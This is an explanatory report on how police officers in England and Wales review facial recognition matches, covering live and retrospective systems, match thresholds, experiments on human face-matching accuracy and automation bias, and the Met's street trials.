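# Officer review and full automation in police surveillance

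## How a machine match reaches a police officer

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face in a photograph or video frame, converts the measurements into numbers, and compares them with those stored for known faces. Police forces in England and Wales use it to find people they want to arrest, to put names to unknown suspects, and to identify people who cannot or will not give their names. The software sometimes picks the wrong person. Police and ministers say that a person checks each match before anyone acts on it. The British government wrote in its public guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), that the police "never rely solely on a machine", and promised that a trained officer will always check what the system has found.

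Officer review is the check that a police officer or police employee makes of a machine's output before the police act on it. The government treats it as the remedy for a fault that testers have measured in the algorithm used to search the national custody-photo database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), an independent testing laboratory, found that in some limited circumstances the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include members of certain demographic groups in its results. The government replied in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that police training and working practices "protect the public from the identified bias", though it also asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

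### From watchlist to arrest

Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by and immediately compares them with a watchlist, the faces police want to find during a given deployment. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a policy in force since July 2026, describes the whole process from scan to officer.

A superintendent or more senior officer authorises the deployment, and staff finalise the watchlist no more than 24 hours before it begins. Most of the watchlist images are custody photographs, which police take after an arrest. The software rejects images too poor to measure. From each of the others it extracts a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the face, which it uses instead of the image in all later comparisons.

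A street camera covers a fairly small area. A typical two-megapixel camera can handle three or four people walking side by side, and current systems need 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of a person's eyes. For each usable face, the software makes a template, compares it with the watchlist and produces similarity scores. A score above the threshold, which the police set in advance, triggers an alert that the passer-by resembles someone on the list. If no score exceeds the threshold, the software immediately deletes the person's biometric data.

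An alert shows the police the face from the video, the face from the watchlist and the score. The operator, who runs the system, and an engagement officer, who deals with the public, share the judgement. The operator is usually close by, although Computer Weekly reports that the Metropolitan Police (the Met, London's main force) has officers monitor its newer lamp-post cameras remotely. Both should allow for anything that might have misled the software, such as glare, rain, a head covering or an old watchlist photograph.

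Police call this step adjudication. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of the national guidance, defines it as a human assessment to decide whether to engage further with the person. Devon & Cornwall's glossary describes the officer as assessing the alert "to engage and further confirm identification", which suggests that the officer will always approach the person. That may just be imprecise wording, since the same policy elsewhere allows the officer to do nothing.

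The operator advises and the engagement officer makes the final decision. Devon & Cornwall Police measure "recognition time", the average delay between a face entering the camera's zone and the alert, and want it short enough for officers to respond before the person has gone too far. The operator looks at the images and hands over to the engagement officer only after the alert, so the person gets further away while they decide.

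If the officer walks over, the check probably becomes much better, because the officer can compare the photograph with a living face, ask questions and perhaps see a driving licence. If the person is the one on the watchlist, the force records a confirmed true alert and the officer decides what to do next. The officer may make an arrest, but would not arrest a missing teenager and might not arrest someone under court-imposed conditions. If it is somebody else, the force records a confirmed false alert, and the encounter should end there unless the officer has another reason to detain the person. Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports that after the one false alert in the Met's Croydon trial, officers spoke to the person and then let them leave.

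So an officer can spot a false alert, one that names the wrong person, either on the screen, before an innocent person is stopped, or in the street, when only the arrest can still be avoided. When a force reports that its checks worked, it matters whether they prevented stops or only arrests.

### What the threshold does

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. Lowering it does the opposite. Testers track both errors, and *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* frames them as two questions, whether the system would correctly identify a person who is on the watchlist and whether it would wrongly identify a person who isn't.

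The Met's live system runs on NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC, and ID Tech Wire gives its default threshold as 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Met used a minimum threshold of 0.6 and has used 0.64 since July 2024. South Wales Police also use 0.64, and their officers must give a full rationale in their application if they want to set a lower threshold. Devon & Cornwall Police chose 0.64 as well.

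These numbers depend on one study, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), which reported NPL's tests of the algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police use. According to the government's guide, at those forces' settings the algorithm had an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist. The chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not on it was at worst 1 in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000 images. The testers found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity at some settings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at the lower settings of 0.58 and 0.56, false identifications rose and there was a significant demographic imbalance that disadvantaged Black people.

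Suppose 12,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist of that size. On the NPL figures the system finds about nine of the ten and wrongly flags two people at most. Now suppose that none of the ten comes to town that day. The camera, the software and the threshold are the same, and every alert the officer sees is false. An officer therefore cannot work out from the threshold alone how far to trust an alert. (Devon & Cornwall's formal tolerance is looser, at one false alert per 1,000 people, or twelve in this crowd, though the force notes that both NPL's tests and South Wales's experience came out much better than that.)

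A score of 0.64 is a point on one product's scale, not a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Essex Police used a setting of 55 with software from another supplier, Corsight, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether that is stricter or laxer than 0.64.

The threshold also limits what review can achieve. Officers see only the faces that score above it, so they can reject a false alert but cannot recover a wanted person whom the software scored too low. A force that lowers its threshold to catch more people also sends its officers more false alerts and relies on them to reject those. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the ones that remain involve faces the software scored as very similar, and officers may well find them similar too.

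### Searches after the event

Every police force in England and Wales uses retrospective facial recognition, which compares a stored image of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The image might come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a witness's phone. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, in ranked order, for a trained user to compare with the image.

In retrospective facial recognition, the user can usually look for longer because the person is not walking away. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* requires users to reach their own view and not assume that a highly ranked face is the right one. A user who accepts a match has to write a report naming the features that look alike, such as the nose, the hairline, a scar or the shape of an ear, and confirming that they considered image quality, lighting and the time between the two photographs.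 The report then goes to an investigator with a warning that it is not an expert comparison and does not meet the evidential rules for recognition.

But the person is also absent, so the officer cannot quickly correct a mistake by talking to them on the pavement. A ranked list of the most similar faces can also look persuasive when the right face is not in the database. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, raise this problem for fingerprint and DNA searches, where a search becomes more likely to turn up a close match to the wrong person as databases grow. The same reasoning seems to apply to faces.

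Under the Met's policy, an accepted match is an intelligence lead that needs further investigation. The steps that investigators "may" take before acting include seeking corroboration, meaning evidence against the person that does not come from the match, but the policy does not require corroboration for every arrest. It leaves constables to consider whether the match gives them reasonable grounds for suspicion, and they must be able to justify any power they use.

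Under the policy, a user who doubts a match because of, say, poor lighting or an old photograph should consider getting a colleague's opinion before rejecting it. The rules on adjudication contain no equivalent step before accepting a match. The extra step makes some sense, since a hasty rejection could let a violent offender go, but it makes rejecting a match slightly more trouble than accepting it exactly when the image gives cause for doubt.

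### The Met's handheld pilot

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person and uses a phone to search for that face. South Wales and Gwent police were already using it in February 2026, when London's mayor confirmed that the Met would run a trial with around 100 devices and about £763,000 of funding (Hackney Citizen, *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*, 2026). The six-month pilot began on 17 November 2026 with 100 trained officers. They work in the West End team, the Territorial Support Group (the Met's public-order unit) and the custody suites at Brixton and Croydon (LBC, *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*).

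The app searches about a million custody images. Commander Nick John, who runs the pilot, told LBC that a check takes about 25 seconds, while other methods could take several hours. Officers took 15 photographs in the first 24 hours. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* describes an early case in which officers identified an intoxicated woman who had been walking into traffic and could not say who she was.

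Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* explains that the system returns only the highest-ranked match above the threshold, rather than a list, and a trained officer then assesses it. The officer must weigh the match with other available information, which can include asking the person directly. A guilty person would deny the match, but so would an innocent person who had been wrongly matched. The officer will usually already doubt the person's word, because the Met allows street searches mainly where it suspects someone of refusing to give their details or giving false ones.

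The score on the phone could also mislead officers. When the Met demonstrated the app on a journalist who had supplied his own photograph, it returned 8,900 out of 9,999, against an accepted threshold of 6,600. Cybernews' *Met Police test new facial recognition app that identifies suspects within seconds* calls this an "accuracy rating", but it appears to be a similarity score, and an officer in a hurry could easily confuse the two. The Met also wants to use matches in custody suites to learn about risks such as self-harm or a history of carrying knives. A wrong match there could give staff another person's warnings, even if it never led to an arrest.

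Campaigners have attacked the policy's approach to consent. Biometric Update reports that officers will seek consent where practicable and photograph people without it where an existing power allows. But Commander John told LBC, "We will not be asking for consent." Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that scanning people without their consent is intrusive. The Met says it will use the results to decide whether to keep, expand, change or drop the system.

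### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the machine's output leads to police action without anyone judging it first.

A single deployment can mix different levels of human involvement. The decision to approach someone after a live alert has a human in the loop. The scanning has a human on the loop, because it runs continuously while the silver commander, the officer in tactical charge, reviews the deployment at intervals and has absolute discretion to suspend it. The software discards everyone below the threshold without human review. This is an automated decision about whom the police will notice, but it is not full automation of police action because no action follows. In a retrospective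 search, a person chooses the face to search for and judges the results, while the software ranks them automatically.

Devon & Cornwall Police state that their system is not "an autonomous machine-based process devoid of user input", which is true on paper. Adensamer and Klausner define automation as reducing or eliminating the human role, so it is a matter of degree, and an officer's role can shrink considerably without a change in policy. If officers approach every person the system flags, the outcomes are the same as under full automation, even though a human is still formally in the loop.

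The same paper compares the "retail bias" of one caseworker, who handles about 3,000 people a year, with the "wholesale bias" of a program that 300 such caseworkers must use, which could affect up to 900,000. Officers who judge for themselves instead of deferring to the software can stop an error from repeating across a whole force.

### When the check counts

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to reject wrong outputs, and does reject them in practice. The reviewer needs enough time to compare two faces before the chance to act has gone. The reviewer also needs usable images and facts from outside the match, and a score is a poor substitute for either. Skill has to be a demonstrated ability to tell similar strangers apart, because a training certificate shows only attendance. Authority means that the officer can reject a match without having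 to overcome opposition.

All four conditions can appear to be met in a policy document even if the check does nothing in practice, so the test should also include actual rejections. The override rate, which is the share of machine outputs that reviewers reject, can mislead on its own because a reviewer who rejects nothing may be careless or may have received only correct alerts. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop is a more useful measure.

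Devon & Cornwall's policy comes close to measuring this by having the force calculate the system's false alert rate before and after the operator dismisses alerts that look wrong. If 10,000 people pass, the system produces ten false alerts and the operator dismisses eight, the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, and review at the screen has caught 80% of the errors. But the policy counts an alert as false when the operator judges it false. If the operator dismisses a genuine match, the wanted person isn't stopped, and the force counts the dismissal as a caught error.

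To get around this, a force needs cases where it already knows the answer. Devon & Cornwall's policy provides for testing the cameras this way, by putting police officers and staff on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd to see how many the system recognises. A force could test its reviewers similarly, by mixing known wrong matches in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers accept.

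## How well people check face matches in experiments

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which matches are wrong, so they can count how many a person accepts. The usual test shows someone two photographs and asks whether both are of the same person. People rarely get this wrong when they know the face, but they do much worse with strangers. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) puts the common error rate for strangers at 20% or more, even with two sharp close-ups. An officer checking an alert is almost always comparing strangers' faces, which the software has already scored as alike.

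### Testing people on the software's own mistakes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, built a test from errors that commercial software makes. They ran four commercial algorithms over 2,290 good-quality photographs of 2,087 people and set four match thresholds for each algorithm. The loosest threshold produced one false match per 1,000 comparisons between different people, and the strictest produced one per million. From each of the three bands between thresholds, they took every algorithm's three highest-scoring false matches, excluding twins. They added three true pairs per algorithm, choosing the lowest-scoring ones that still cleared the strictest threshold.

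The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs on an iPad, all from the same algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same, with "I am not sure" in the middle. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes.

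The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the wrong pairs from the loosest band and 21% of those from the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true pairs. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but their figures show a smaller fall, from about 91% of errors caught to 79%, while the share of errors missed more than doubled.

With a stricter match threshold, the false matches left for reviewers to catch are mostly between people who look very alike. A better algorithm has the same effect, because an agency can run it at a stricter threshold without losing too many true matches.

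Government figures suggest that British police use a much stricter software setting than any in this experiment. The worst-case figure for the Met and South Wales software is one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, or one error in 60 million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse at settings stricter than one in a million, though they had too few photographs to find pairs the software would confuse at those settings. Blurred street images might make the checks easier, if they lead the software to confuse people who don't look much alike to a human eye.

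The choice of algorithm also mattered. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted some products' wrong matches more often than others', with a nearly twofold difference between the highest and lowest, although the four products were about equally accurate. A force could therefore unknowingly choose, from two equally accurate systems, the one whose mistakes its officers are more likely to miss. But each algorithm supplied only three wrong pairs per band, so a single pair of lookalikes could explain much of the difference. The 67% figure is even less reliable, because the four sets of questions shared most of their true pairs and the figure came from only six different ones.

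### Sensitivity and leaning

A reviewer might accept a wrong match because the two faces look the same to them, or because they notice a difference and still lean towards "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the ability from the leaning. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone tells true pairs from wrong ones:

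d′ = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of wrong pairs accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who accepts true and wrong pairs equally often has a d′ of zero. In the loosest band, the 67% acceptance rate for true pairs converts to 0.44 and the 8.5% rate for wrong pairs to −1.37, so d′ is their difference, 1.81. In the strictest band, d′ was 1.24. On the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test for which people made the final choice of pairs, d′ is between 1.64 and 1.75, so the software's errors in the strictest band were harder to judge than the pairs people had chosen.

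The leaning, which psychologists call the criterion, is the average of the same two z-scores with the sign reversed. A positive number means the person leans towards "different". It fell from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest, and Edakoth and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers became less inclined to answer "different". That seems doubtful, because the volunteers saw the bands shuffled together and could not have known which band a pair came from. More probably, the strict-band faces looked more alike. The calculation uses the same 67% for every band, so any rise in wrong acceptances changes both measures.

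### A thousand alerts

Suppose a live system produces 1,000 alerts and 40 of them name the wrong person. Reviewers who did as well as the volunteers in the strictest band would reject about 32 of those 40 and approve about 8. They would also reject about 317 of the 960 correct alerts. The share of errors would fall from 4% before review to about 1.3% among the approved alerts. Nine in ten of the reviewers' rejections would be mistakes, although their override rate of about 35% would look vigilant.

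A police force would be unlikely to tolerate losing a third of its genuine matches, so its officers would probably lean further towards accepting. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much more often they would then accept false matches. The table keeps d′ at 1.24 and changes only how far officers lean towards accepting. The first row uses the rates from the experiment, and the other rows are calculated from the formula.

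| Correct alerts accepted | Correct alerts rejected, of 960 | Wrong alerts let through, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 317 | 8 |
| 80% | 192 | 14 |
| 90% | 96 | 21 |
| 95% | 48 | 26 |

An officer who tells faces apart as well as the volunteers did, and who approves 95% of correct alerts, also approves most of the incorrect ones.

Real rates will differ from all four rows. The same-person pairs in the experiment were unusually hard, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different", so 67% is probably too low for ordinary alerts. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious, whereas 96% of the alerts in the example are correct. The photographs were frontal and evenly lit, with neutral expressions, and street video is usually worse. The researchers also hid the algorithm's verdict, while an officer sees a face only because the software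 has reported a match.

Seeing the person face to face may help less than expected. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. If officers check matches more accurately when they stop someone in the street, the reason is probably more that they can ask questions and see documents than that they have a better view of the face.

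### Picking from a list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people use candidate lists. They built the lists from real passport photographs with an early version of Cognitec's DBScan, the product line that British police use to search the national custody database. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million Australian passport holders. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

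The 48 untrained participants, who were students and members of the public, got 47.6% of the lists of possible matches right. The 24 passport staff, who used face recognition software at work and checked about 60 lists a day, got 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist facial examiners, whose job was detailed comparison in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1%.

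These faces were hard to match because many of the applicants were children or teenagers and the photographs were taken years apart. But in a separate experiment, 36 students with no time limit for each list got only 45.1% right, even with adult faces. Much of the difficulty probably came from how well the software finds similar faces. White and colleagues found that people made mistakes about as often when the applicant was missing from the list as when the applicant was on it, and concluded that software searching an enormous database finds more convincing wrong faces than human experimenters do.

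The examiners missed the right face as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong face much less often, which matters to an innocent suspect. White and colleagues suggest that examiners are especially good at seeing differences between faces. The Met's retrospective policy, by contrast, requires a user who accepts a match to write down the features that look alike.

### Seeing the verdict first

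Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet of face pairs and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that the labels came from a computer or from another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

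Volunteers accepted 25% of mismatched face pairs as matches when the pairs were labelled "same person", 17% when they were labelled "different people" and 19% when they had no label. Acceptance of true matches varied less, at 72%, 66% and 70% respectively. The labels hardly changed how well volunteers could tell matches from mismatches (d′ was between 1.24 and 1.39, with overlapping margins of error), but they did change how readily volunteers called a pair a match.

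Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the machine's output more often, but there is no sign that they looked less hard. This suggests that officers could study the faces as closely as before and still say yes on weaker evidence. An earlier study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), had instead proposed that labels draw attention away from the faces, a problem officers could fix by looking for longer.

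The volunteers were as easily swayed by a human verdict as by a computer's, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone. Two officers sharing the decision, as in Devon & Cornwall, therefore probably provide less than two full checks, because the engagement officer already knows the software's result and a colleague's opinion.

The effect was modest. An increase from 19% to 25% would let through two or three more of the 40 wrong alerts. But these labels were right only half the time, and a police system that is right 96% of the time would give officers a better reason to go along with it. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and the rest read "unresolved". According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people followed them even when the researchers had told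 them not to. That paper also found that people rely on the algorithm more when they have to hurry. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm had more influence when masks hid part of the face, and both effects would apply to an officer with seconds to judge a half-covered face.

### Scores and criminal records beside the face

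Police systems often show officers more than whether a face matches. The Met's phone app returns a number, and a custody record includes information about the person's past. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both kinds of information on 149 American adults online. Each participant did two mock searches, comparing a surveillance camera image of a suspect with three similar faces, none of which was the suspect's.

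In one search, the faces carried "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated the face marked 98 as most like the suspect (4.21 out of 7) and the face marked 84 as least like him (3.20). They were then asked which man, if any, had committed the crime, and the scores made no difference to their answers. The 110 people who picked someone split almost evenly, with 34.5% choosing the face marked 98 and 33.6% the face marked 84.

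In the other search the researchers attached random snippets of biography. One man had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions. More than a quarter chose the man who had been in prison at the time and so couldn't have done it. (Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates.)

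The experiment can't support the conclusion that a criminal record misleads people and a score doesn't. The faces in the search with scores were all white and those in the search with biographies were all black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just seen, and the researchers kept the rest despite having planned to exclude them.

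Scores or rankings may influence specialists too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the order of fingerprint search results before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The finding about records is nevertheless more worrying for police, because almost anyone wrongly matched from a custody database will have a police record.

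### When wrong matches are rare

In most of these experiments, at least half of the pairs show two different people, whereas hardly any alerts in a good live deployment are wrong. Research on airport baggage X-rays showed that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) tested whether people miss more face mismatches when mismatches are rare. Over four experiments, they used photographs taken about a year and a half apart and varied whether 50% or 10% of the pairs showed different people. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when only 10% of pairs were mismatched. Davis and colleagues report that the share missed in these experiments rose from 20% to 45%, while Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists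 with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, report a rise from 25% to nearly 50%. If officers missed 45% of mismatches, 18 of the 40 wrong alerts would get through.

Papesh and Goldinger let people correct a first answer, made them state how certain they were, and allowed them a second look at the faces, but none of these changes removed the effect. Davis and colleagues reported that the wrong acceptances were quicker than the correct rejections, which suggests that people stopped looking once they had seen enough resemblance.

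Not every study has found that people miss more wrong pairs when those pairs are rare. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) lists two studies in which people spotted wrong pairs about equally well however rare they were. In their own first experiment, Davis and colleagues told nobody how common wrong pairs would be, and people of ordinary ability did slightly better when wrong pairs were rare. In their second, they told 841 people with above-average scores on face recognition tests what to expect. These people correctly rejected 85% of wrong pairs when 10% of pairs were wrong, and 86% when half were. But their recognition of true pairs fell from 80% to 70% when true pairs were rare.

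People's expectations seem to matter more than the actual number of matches and mismatches. Officers form expectations from briefings and earlier alerts. If nearly every alert has been right, they will probably start to expect a match, and if most have been wrong, they may dismiss a correct one. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford and colleagues (2020) found that when 80% of pairs were of one kind, matching or mismatched, people made more errors on the rarer kind. They guess that fewer than 1% of airline passengers show a fake ID, and argue that laboratory studies therefore probably understate the errors in everyday identity checks. False alerts from an accurate police system would likewise be much rarer than mismatched pairs were in any of these experiments.

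### Who does the checking

People differ widely in how well they match faces. Super-recognisers are roughly the top 2%, and their ability is largely inherited. In Davis and colleagues' first experiment, 317 super-recognisers rejected 94% of wrong pairs and accepted 86% of true ones, while 452 people of typical ability rejected 78% and accepted 69%. The super-recognisers' sensitivity (d′) was 3.17, compared with 1.64 for the typical group. At those rates, super-recognisers would let through two or three of the 40 wrong alerts and typical reviewers about nine. Super-recognisers would also wrongly reject fewer than half as many genuine matches. But 100 officers picked without regard to this ability, as those carrying the Met's phones might be, would be expected to include only about two super-recognisers.

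Experience alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy. In the eight-face test, length of service was unrelated to accuracy, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The 2014 passport study also found that some officers were very accurate, but neither training nor years in the job explained why. Experience likely doesn't help in part because staff seldom find out when they were wrong. White and colleagues cite research in which feedback on each answer improved accuracy, as did working in groups.

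The evidence on training is limited. Davis and colleagues asked some participants to rate the similarity of particular features before answering. Rating the eyebrows, nose and mouth improved results a little in their first experiment. In the second, the only gain came from rating the ears, face shape and jawline, which raised correct rejections from 86% to 89%. Fifty pairs took about half an hour with the ratings and 12 minutes without. Facial examiners consistently do better than untrained people, but the Australian data don't show how much of their advantage comes from training and how much from existing ability. A force that wants better reviewers would probably gain more from testing officers and choosing the best than from training everyone.

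*Understanding face matching*, a 2022 review, reports that over a long session people get worse at spotting pairs of faces that belong to different people, while their accuracy on true pairs stays about the same. Time pressure and lack of sleep also make people worse at spotting wrong pairs. A tired reviewer therefore approves more wrong matches but about as many right ones, so a supervisor who looks only at successful identifications would not notice the problem.

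### Whether people make the result worse

People who check face matches also overrule the software when it is right, which is a serious argument against having them check at all. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, every true pair had a higher score than every wrong pair, so a computer using the strictest threshold would have sorted all 12 pairs correctly. The volunteers made all the errors. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the researchers chose the pairs by score. Mueller and colleagues ran a fairer test, with an algorithm's real output and 10% wrong pairs. The algorithm made no errors, and none of the people who saw its answers was as accurate. Edakoth and colleagues cite other work in which reviewers lowered accuracy by overriding correct decisions or failing to catch errors, especially when the images were poor.

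In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave very difficult pairs of face images to 57 facial examiners, 30 facial reviewers (professionals who make quicker, less rigorous comparisons), 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. They also tested four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

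The median score was 0.93 for examiners, 0.87 for reviewers, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students. The professionals and super-recognisers had three months to finish the test, while the students did it in one sitting. The best algorithm scored 0.96. The researchers then rescaled that algorithm's score for each pair to match the human ratings and averaged the two. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave a median score of a perfect 1.0, better than combining two examiners. Averaging can help because people and software tend to make mistakes on different pairs, so when one is wrong but unsure, the other's confident correct answer can outweigh the mistake.

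Police review doesn't combine judgements in this way, because the officer knows the software's result before looking. Averaging would require blind review, in which the officer rates the faces without knowing that result. It can also fail to help when either the person or the algorithm is much less accurate than the other. Adding the weakest algorithm to an examiner brought no improvement, and slides about the study from NIST, the American standards institute where Phillips works, show a range of weaker participants for whom the best algorithm was more accurate alone than in combination. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2017, so that range has probably grown and may now include most police officers.

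Accuracy scores treat a missed suspect and a wrongful stop as equal errors. A force may reasonably weigh them differently, so accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter. In the example, the volunteers wrongly rejected 317 genuine alerts, but they also spared 32 people a stop for someone else's offence. Software acting alone on the same alerts would have spared none of those 32.

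## What officers do with live alerts on the street

In most of these experiments, people compared good photographs and nothing depended on their answers. An officer who receives a live alert may have a few seconds, a crowd in the way and a radio that doesn't work. The closest study of what officers do then comes from London, where the Met ran ten trial deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, at Stratford, Soho and Romford. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, attended briefings and debriefings, talked to the teams who made the stops, and sat in the control rooms while officers judged alerts. Daragh Murray did the legal analysis. They checked their counts with the Met's technical staff.

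### From 46 alerts to eight matches

The system produced 46 alerts at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.55, well below the 0.64 that the Met uses now. Fussey and Murray excluded three alerts that came before the street teams were ready and one that repeated an earlier match. The table shows what happened to the other 42.

| Deployment | Usable alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
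|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts (38%), including two in which the software had matched people of different sexes. They judged the other 26 credible enough to act on, lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were the wrong person. Officers were supposed to accept an alert if they thought it was more likely than not to be right. If they had judged this well, more than half of the people they stopped should have been correct matches, but only 36% were.

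If all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught 16 of 30 wrong alerts, or just over half. This count leaves out the four people they lost. The true share may be lower, because nobody checked the identity of the people officers let pass, and control-room staff sometimes doubted correct alerts. In Soho, staff were starting to conclude that an age difference ruled out a match when a colleague who had already left the van stopped the person and confirmed that they were wanted. In Romford, staff rejected another correct alert, but street officers made the arrest anyway.

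Press coverage made the result sound more certain than it was. Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate and that the Met had attacked the findings. The 81% figure counts everyone except the eight confirmed matches as an error, including 20 people whose identity nobody checked. Of the people officers did check, 64% were the wrong person.

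Officers accepted the system's first seven usable alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, when the system matched a passer-by to a photograph of a much older woman. From then on they rejected 16 of 35. In early briefings, officers heard that human judgement was critical but also that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", which probably made them less likely to question alerts. Fussey and Murray saw less overconfidence in the technology towards the end, but watchlists and locations had also changed, so experience may not fully explain the increase in rejections.

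Officers can't correct an out-of-date watchlist by comparing faces. One of the eight confirmed matches was a person at Romford whose case the justice system had already dealt with. The software and the officers both identified the person correctly, but the police no longer had any reason to stop them.

### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers' habits and working arrangements favoured a stop when there was doubt. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to the street before making up their minds, so that they had time to think while colleagues looked for the person. Every time they did this, someone tried to stop the person, even when the control room later decided that the match was wrong. At Romford in February 2019, officers in the van adopted a rule that if they disagreed, the street team should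 intervene.

At Stratford, the street team stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, which added to the pressure because anyone who triggered an alert walked past within seconds. Moving the team further away would have given the control room longer to think, but made it easier to lose the person.

In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing*, Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) describe an alert in Soho after which the radio and tablets both failed. The officer who had been judging the images had made up his mind almost instantly, and he went after the wrong person on foot. A slower look at the images showed that the passer-by lacked the moles on the watchlist face and had different coloured eyes.

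At the February Romford deployment, street officers carried phones that received alerts at the same moment as staff in the van. The Met intended the phones partly as a second check, but street officers never turned down a stop that the van staff had asked for, and they frequently made stops that the van staff had decided against. Street officers made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice. Waiting for the van staff's decision would have prevented the three wrong stops but lost at least one of the two arrests. The phones also displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold, which the main system would have discarded.

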